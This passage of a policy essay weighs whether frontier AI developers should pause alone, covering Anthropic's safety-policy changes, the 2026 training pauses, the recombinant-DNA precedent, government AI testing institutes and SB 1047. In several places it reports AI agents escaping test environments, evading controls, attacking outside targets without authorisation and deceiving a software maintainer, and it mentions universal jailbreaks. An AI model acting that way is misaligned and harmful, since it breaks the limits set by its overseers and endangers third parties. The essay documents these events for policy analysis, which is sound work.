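The required share is never larger than *c*, however safe the developer is. A company that is unlikely to be first therefore cannot claim that its withdrawal would add much danger, and a company that is no safer than its rivals does not reduce the danger by staying in the race.

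The two sides disagree about every term. On *s*/*r*, Amodei thinks developers who make the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this to mean that good operations and moderate caution are enough, and called the standard Anthropic aims at "woefully inadequate". On thezvi's view, even the best developer's risk is close to everyone else's, so a small effect on rivals would justify a pause. Nobody has measured either quantity, and every company has a motive to think it is the careful one.

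Anthropic has reason to rate its chances, *c*, highly. It let METR, a model-testing organisation, see its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. In the model, a higher *c* strengthens the case for carrying on, which is awkward because a company raises its *c* by racing.

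The widest gap is over *d*. Anthropic expects rivals to carry on, which puts *d* near zero. Amodei's account of a "race to the top" would make it negative. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A company that left the race would lose this influence, and its rivals might become less careful. But Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and thezvi objects that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. If so, a pause would slow rivals, and *d* would be positive. The sign of *d* depends on which influence is stronger, and so far the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

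The model treats a pause as permanent, but a temporary pause can lower the total risk. If the developer stops for a few weeks to improve its safeguards, it might cut its own risk from 5% to 3% while its chance of being first slips from 0.3 to 0.25. The total risk would then fall from 8.5% to 8.25%, even if no rival responds. If its chance slips to 0.2 instead, the total rises to 8.6%. A short pause by one developer can therefore make sense on the developers' own reasoning if it improves safety and rivals are not too close behind.

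### Rejecting the comparison

Someone who objects to imposing risk without consent will not accept any of these totals as an answer. In the first row of the table, the careful developer contributes 0.3 × 5%, or 1.5 percentage points, to the total risk. If it pauses, the total may be higher, but the developer contributes none of it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. A colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought that a theory which only compares the two outcomes misses something, because each of us is responsible for our own actions in a way that we are not responsible for those of others. On this view, George may refuse without showing that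 his refusal makes the world safer.

Developers can reply that the people at risk would surely prefer 8.5% to 10%, and would choose the careful company if asked. They may be right, but nobody has asked those people, who might well choose a third option, a law that slows every company at once. A single developer leaves this option out of its comparison because it cannot enact a law.

Campaigners have mainly been asking for all developers to slow down together. The 2023 letter was addressed to all laboratories, and the 2025 statement calls for a prohibition, so fears about one company pausing alone do not answer either. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to agree with campaigners up to a point. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that both have suggested no company can slow down alone without action by regulators. The remaining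 dispute is about what a company should do while no law requires a general slowdown, and whether it should help to pass one.

Some critics told NPR that a joint slowdown could consolidate the power of the largest laboratories just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). How far this is true would depend on the rule, since a limit that binds only companies at the frontier lets the others close the gap, while one that stops everybody preserves the current ranking.

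### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised something close to a unilateral pause. In the first version of its safety framework, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, from February 2026, contains no such unconditional promise.

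Anthropic changed the rule mainly because rivals might carry on if it paused. It wrote that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, and that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. Semafor reported that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic wrote in the policy that the scenario of a careful company pausing while careless ones moved on "has not yet arisen", but it thought the scenario likely enough to prepare for.

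Besides the unclear test results and the political climate, Anthropic cited a practical problem. It had met its requirements so far at reasonable cost, but the safeguards it had sketched for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It could have kept the pledge by defining those safeguards so loosely that compliance was easy, but it said this would have betrayed the pledge's purpose. The explanation was candid, but it also means that the company withdrew its promise to stop just before keeping it became difficult.

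Anthropic still makes two firm promises to delay, both tied to what competitors do. The first is to match rivals who can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. The second applies if Anthropic has an AI model able to automate AI research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In terms of the model, Anthropic promises to pause when pausing would hardly lower *c*, which is when a pause gives up the least. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and described the addition as mostly a clarification.

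Readers disagreed over how much had changed. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described a company giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable itself. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some said that advocates of such pledges had always expected them to work through government policy and had discussed escape clauses. Another replied that it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as lapsing whenever others did not delay. Anthropic's own description favours the last commenter's reading, since it says the earlier policy had committed the company to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

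### The pauses of 2026

Five months later, companies began to pause anyway. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in July that the breach had forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together. The statement, which thezvi quoted at length in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not call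 for a pause. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if they ever needed to, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* put it, and they agreed on little else. OpenAI endorsed the request but placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future", in a statement that thezvi also quoted.

Developers announced more pauses in August. OpenAI said on August 18 that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula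 One, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, but noted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

Nothing stopped any company from overtaking, and the industry kept releasing models. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a day after announcing its own pause, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI began to offer GPT-6 Astra to selected customers two days after that. The companies had trained these models earlier, so the releases show only that none of them treated a rival's pause as a reason to hold back a finished product. Outsiders cannot see whether any company sped up or slowed down its training in response, which is what *d* measures.

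In his September essay Amodei turned this improvised caution into a plan. He had thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, since nobody could have used the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he thought researchers could learn from them and that an extra year or two "could greatly reduce the risk". He also thought that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and on limits to the pace, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. He warned that the second would need government support, because some forms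 of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting" training. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies alone slowed down enough to gain a year or two, they would use up that entire lead, so his plan depends on Chinese cooperation or on export controls that slow China as well.

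The American government did not want to make developers slow down. On 26 September President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later, as he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI had just announced that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models after another agent evaded its controls. It said it would resume only when it was confident of better safeguards. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within the week, though it restricted access at first.

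On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. This was the closest a developer had yet come to deliberately pausing alone. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). According to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, while smaller research runs continued. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than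 people an AI system may become. In early December it was too soon to know whether rivals would use the weeks to catch up.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that outsiders had seen neither the original start date nor any way to check the new one. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in October, among the risks to investors in its share prospectus. The newsletter conceded, however, that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so something was probably delayed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, WPXI reported. Index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise may owe little to the announcement, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as ruinous.

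The delay weakens the claim that a company cannot pause alone, at least when the pause lasts only weeks. It does not satisfy people who think developers should by default wait for somebody entitled to accept the risk, because Anthropic will resume once Anthropic is satisfied. The same is true of OpenAI's pauses. Amodei also wrote, in brackets, that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", and he attached no condition about competitors. If the argument about rivals were the only consideration, a company with no influence on its rivals should carry on as long as its risk was lower than theirs, even at 40% against 50%. By promising to stop, Amodei accepts that there is some level of risk his company may not impose whatever others do, but he gives no figure for it.

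### The recombinant-DNA precedent

Scientists once stopped work for the reason campaigners give. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a human gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment because colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer.

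In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off from experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance and from experiments that would insert genes from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. At the time, no public body had the expertise to regulate the work. Berg later recalled that all scientists observed the halt.

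About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under physical and biological containment matched to the estimated danger, and that some experiments should still wait. In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, the NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded. The agency relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

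For people who want developers to slow down, the case shows that experts can stop before anyone is competent to regulate them, ask a public body to take over, and resume within a tolerable time. It is an imperfect model of public choice. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed it. The panel let the work go ahead with extra precautions.

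The scientists also had much less to lose. Most of them relied on public grants, so a funder could enforce the rules by withdrawing money, and a few months' delay could at most lose them the credit for being first. They set aside only a small part of their work. A frontier developer that stops training gives up the products it would sell next year. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November, had to warn investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and cost it revenue, as Tech Trenches noted. Its competitors also draw on private capital, so no public funder can stop them by withholding a grant.

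Soon after biologists agreed to restrain their recombinant DNA research, companies began to commercialize the technique. Genentech, the first big company built on it, was founded in 1976, and the NIH guidelines did not bind private firms that took no federal money. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to industry in 1977 and 1978 but passed none of them.

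## The reply that AI safety institutes are building the expertise

The biologists who halted their experiments in 1974 asked a public agency to acquire the knowledge it lacked. Governments have since set up AI safety institutes to acquire that kind of knowledge about AI, although AI developers have not halted their work. If these institutes can already estimate the risks, step 3 of the developers' argument is wrong about expertise, and a legislature could supply the missing authority by passing a law.

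### Britain's AI Security Institute

The reply is strongest in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government later renamed it the AI Security Institute. By its own account, the institute receives £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 researchers in May 2024. It also has priority use of public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

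Some of the AI Security Institute's expertise came from the developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This weakens the claim that only developers know frontier models well enough to judge them, since people who learned the work at a company can do it for a government. The state may also have information that companies lack. In October 2024 the institute argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national-security information in their tests. A company can test a model's knowledge of a weapon, but it is less likely to know who is trying to build one.

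Developers give the institute models before release. For some tests they let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it can measure everything a model can do. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

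### Two tests of hacking ability

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two ways the institute tested the version of Mythos Preview it received.

In the first test, called capture the flag, the researchers hide a piece of data (the flag) in a computer system, and the model can retrieve it only by finding and exploiting a weakness. The institute grades the tasks by difficulty as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. At the practitioner and expert levels, each model made five runs and could use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level.

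Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed the attack in three, which no model had done before, and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

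With only ten attempts, three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate, assuming each attempt had the same chance of success. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against strong defences. The model failed on a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

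The results probably understate the danger in one respect, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests in general can make models look less capable than they are, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. A public body estimating these risks therefore needs money for computing as well as for salaries.

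Cyberattacks are probably the easiest catastrophic risk to test, because a simulated network can behave much like a real one. The institute also studies biological and chemical risks, but it has to use tests that resemble the real harm less closely, because no one can safely test whether a model helps a person start an epidemic.

### Whether it found what developers had missed

The institute mostly confirmed what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview when it held the model back. The confirmation was still useful, because a company that calls its own product frighteningly capable is also advertising it, and the institute had no commercial interest in the model.

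The AI Security Institute's work on safeguards is better evidence that it finds things developers miss. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of models released between 2022 and October 2025. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, the institute's testers found "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every frontier model they tested. Developers know their safeguards are imperfect, but they can hardly have known about every one of these flaws and left them all unfixed. The institute says it helped to fix critical vulnerabilities it had found. BABL AI also noted that some newer safeguards took far more time and skill to defeat, which suggests that the attacks, or the developers' own efforts, were having some effect.

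On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute also announced that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack harms a target by tampering with software it relies on. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had been offering Astra to customers for more than three weeks. The institute had tested the model before release, so the company may have learned of the problem before the public did.

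Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* went further and credited the institute with uncovering behaviour that the companies had not anticipated. That is plausible, but to check it, outsiders would need to know what each developer had found before the institute's tests, which companies rarely publish.

### The incident in its own tests

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that one of its evaluations had gone wrong. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of a new simulated network with an existing one. The researchers ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models acting as agents, meaning the models worked on their own over many steps. The agents had access to the open internet so they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off.

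In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, 19 in all by the institute's count. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that the margin had been narrow in several cases.

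Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine runs out of 43, or about one in five. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate of misbehaviour. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute could not say how far the agents believed the exercise was fictional.

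The institute explained that it had weighed the risk of open internet access for earlier models and found it acceptable, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had set a risk tolerance on behalf of strangers, apparently without putting a number on it, and had let it go out of date. A developer could make the same mistake, and the public body with the most expertise in testing frontier models was no better protected against it.

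The institute's failure gives little reason to trust developers more, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed comparable incidents in their own tests in the same weeks. The institute published a detailed account of the failure, including the judgement it regretted. It also planned a review by METR and began to tighten its controls on internet access and to monitor tests as they run. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to promote the developers' new tools, but a government body would have little reason to report its own mistake for that purpose.

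### Access by permission

No law requires developers to give the institute their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without having given it to the institute, although American government testers had received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to the model.

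Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treated this as the end of an American block, while The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan said that a country that relies on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

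The developer or the American government can therefore end the institute's access to a model, and Britain has no authority over either. Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. But a company could respond by not selling there, and the law would do little about risks that arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally in California.

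A tester that depends on developers' goodwill for access also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The reports on Mythos 5 and Astra suggest that the institute has so far resisted that temptation. But its expertise would still become outdated if it lost access. After a year, much of what it knew would be about models that developers had already replaced.

### The American centre

The United States has jurisdiction over most frontier developers, so its testing body could matter more than Britain's. The Biden administration created it within the Commerce Department as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its communications (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI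 Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US centre was in poor condition in November 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. A director hired in April was fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials said anonymously that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while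 others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The centre still does some technical work in public. In July it and the British institute jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In October it issued guidance with two security agencies on handling incidents during training and testing. The company Scale AI also produced a test for dangerous chemistry through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

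Much of the government's testing now happens elsewhere and in secret. Executive Order 14409, signed by Trump on 2 June 2026, tells national-security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Any model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement because nobody outside can catch errors, and proposed that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. The order rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

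On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the order called for. It did not release the document or the measures it would use, or say when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Five weeks later the framework was still secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies were required to release results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and had found the process "productive". In October the Federation of American Scientists still described the benchmarking as classified and noted that "covered frontier model" had no public definition.

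The secrecy makes American expertise hard to judge. The NSA may understand AI-assisted hacking better than CAISI or the developers do. But the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and the public cannot check whether it is any good.

In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

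The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If it does not pass both before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. Obernolte also wrote a broader AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan. By 1 December she was reworking it and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A separate House bill, introduced on 10 November, would make NSA reviews compulsory and generally require developers to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment.

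### Estimates without a limit

The institutes have not yet said how much risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute had listed nearly 100 posts on its blog by late October 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions an acceptable level of risk. Its mandate does not require it to set one. The institute describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments "so they can keep the public safe" and supports developers' "safety-related decisions", so others make the decisions. When it published its trends report, Leung told Computer Weekly that the institute's job was to "cut through speculation with rigorous science". Eastern Eye noted that the institute does not approve or ban models.

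An invented example shows how much the institute's figures leave to others. Suppose that a new model leads criminals to attempt 1,000 extra attacks a year, that 20% of their targets are as weakly defended as the simulated network, that each attack on such a target succeeds 30% of the time, and that each success costs £1 million. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × £1 million = £60 million a year.

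The institute's test supplies only the 30% figure. Because that figure comes from just ten attempts, the loss could be between £14 million and £130 million. Other officials, such as police and cyber-defence staff, would have to supply the rest of the estimate, and somebody would still have to judge whether the loss was acceptable.

The institute has come closest to the question of risk tolerance in its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Such an argument requires no risk tolerance, because a model that can't do harm poses no risk to accept or refuse. Once a model can take over a simulated network, its developer has to argue instead that the safeguards are good enough, and somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is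 acceptable.

The American agencies leave that question to the organisations themselves. Their voluntary October guidance recommends that an organisation start or resume training, testing or deployment only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) called the guidance the first government effort of its kind. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 does not set a risk tolerance either, because when a model crosses it, the government only asks to examine the model, and the developer may refuse.

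Supporters of the institutes can accept this, because a research body probably should not choose the public's risk tolerance, just as the people who measure air pollution should not decide how much of it a city must breathe. Their reply works if an elected government can use the institutes' estimates to choose a limit. The British institute shows that a government can acquire much of the necessary expertise within three years, but it is not yet clear whether ministers will use that expertise to set a limit.

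### A gap that somebody chose

The American case gives the developers' argument some support. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, where the civilian testing centre, CAISI, has $10 million a year and no permanent director. It could hardly check the risk assessments of five large companies, let alone defend a limit against their lawyers, so it is not ready to set risk tolerances.

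That weakness results from government choices and has little to do with how hard AI is to understand. Britain, which has no major developer of its own, set up its institute at about the same time and spends eight times as much. Congress chose the $10 million, which is about one eight-thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. Officials also chose to fire a director within days, stop publishing reports and keep the testing framework secret.

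Developers can answer that the gap exists whoever caused it, and that they still have to decide about their next model. That is true for the next model, but the arrangement they describe lasts until a competent public body exists, and such a body is getting no closer if governments can run down expertise as well as build it up. In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart jointly published pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two years later, with far more capable models to test, the American centre had stopped publishing such reports. Some developers say they want this reversed, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

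## The reply that the argument delays oversight

OpenAI has asked for a stronger American testing centre, as one would expect of a company that wanted competent public oversight. Critics are wary of such requests because developers have also fought bills that would have given public bodies power over them. These critics see the developers' argument as a delaying tactic, in which companies say that government is not ready, help to keep it unready, and go on choosing their own risk tolerances.

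### Motive, effect and soundness

That accusation combines three claims: that developers make the argument to delay regulation, that the argument does delay regulation whatever developers intend, and that the argument is therefore unsound.

Critics most readily question the industry's motives. In CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that sponsored a California AI safety bill that year, said liability was "alien to tech. That's what they're worried about". In the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said some people in the industry opposed all AI regulation "no matter how limited or narrow".

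The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* is mainly about the effect of arguments against regulation. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, described a "narrative attack on AI regulation" and a growing "regulatory chill" in Europe. Such a chill could occur even if every executive were sincere, since officials may well delay if honest experts advise them to.

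Few critics say outright that the argument is unsound. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and accused it of breaking its own safety rules, comes closest. He told CalMatters that he would not rely on OpenAI to follow those rules once money, power and reputation were at stake. His distrust is a reason to reject the last step of the developers' argument, but it depends on how companies behave under pressure, not on why they make the argument.

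A bad motive does not make a claim false. A tobacco company that says its rival's cigarettes cause cancer is right, even if it hopes to gain from saying so. Motive does affect how far outsiders should trust developers about things only developers can see, such as how well their safeguards work. But outsiders need little of that trust to check the claim that no competent public body exists, because anyone can look at the budgets and the laws.

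The claim about effect raises a different problem, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen described in the early 1990s. A kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A family friend could give the parents the same argument as advice, but the kidnapper can't use it to justify himself, because he is the one withholding the child. Similarly, if a developer helps to prevent a competent public body from existing, an onlooker might still conclude that the developer should set a careful tolerance in the meantime, but the developer can't use the body's absence to justify itself.

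### A test of sincerity

Someone who sincerely regrets the lack of a competent public body would support funding one and giving it power, instead of citing the lack as a reason not to create one, as someone using it as cover would.

The test has to cover both money and power. A company gives up little by supporting a body that only tests models, since it gets free expert help and can tell customers that the government has examined its product. One answer doesn't settle whether a company is sincere, because a sincere company may oppose an agency it thinks badly designed, and a cynical one may back a weak agency to head off a strong one. The test should therefore also consider what alternative the company proposed and whether it later supported that proposal. Letters to legislators are especially useful evidence because they are dated and request specific changes.

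### The fight over SB 1047

In February 2024, Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The June version would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The legislature would have set a tolerance in words, and the state's attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

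The bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division inside an existing state agency. The division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, advised the attorney general on violations, accredited outside auditors and, from 2027, updated the definition of the models covered. It would have charged fees to cover its costs, so unlike the American testing centre, it would not have depended on yearly appropriations. The division was modest, but it was the kind of body that developers argue is missing.

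Industry objected that the science was not ready. In a May letter published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), a coalition of trade groups wrote that lawmakers should let the federal standards agency, NIST, finish its work, after which safety protocols "could be considered". In June Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and said that industry and governments were working together to choose tests. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. None of these objections included a proposal for a public body that could impose a limit.

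#### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of amendments, including one to "Eliminate the Frontier Model Division". Lack of expertise was one of its reasons. It wrote that the new state bodies would "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models" and would have a broad but vague mandate in a field without established best practices. It also wrote that officials might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's other amendments the state would no longer prescribe standards, which would leave the division with little to do.

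Inexperience is a poor reason to drop a proposed agency, because every new regulator lacks experience until it hires people who have it. Anthropic did not suggest hiring engineers or lending its own. Its point about best practices is better, because hiring cannot quickly provide scientific knowledge that nobody has yet. Anthropic said that applying its own safety framework to its first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities.

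The company wrote that the private sector lacked "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks, and it still wanted the state to make developers publish a protocol and tell the truth about it. The state could also act against an imminent catastrophe. Otherwise, the state would enforce the law only after a disaster, when a court would consider whether a weak protocol had contributed and could hold the developer liable.

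This would have let the company judge what risk was acceptable until something went wrong, and then a court would have judged it. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $20 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most 2% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Anthropic proposed using an existing agency instead of the division, but that agency's only stated power would have been to raise the cost threshold and so exempt more models.

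#### The August amendments

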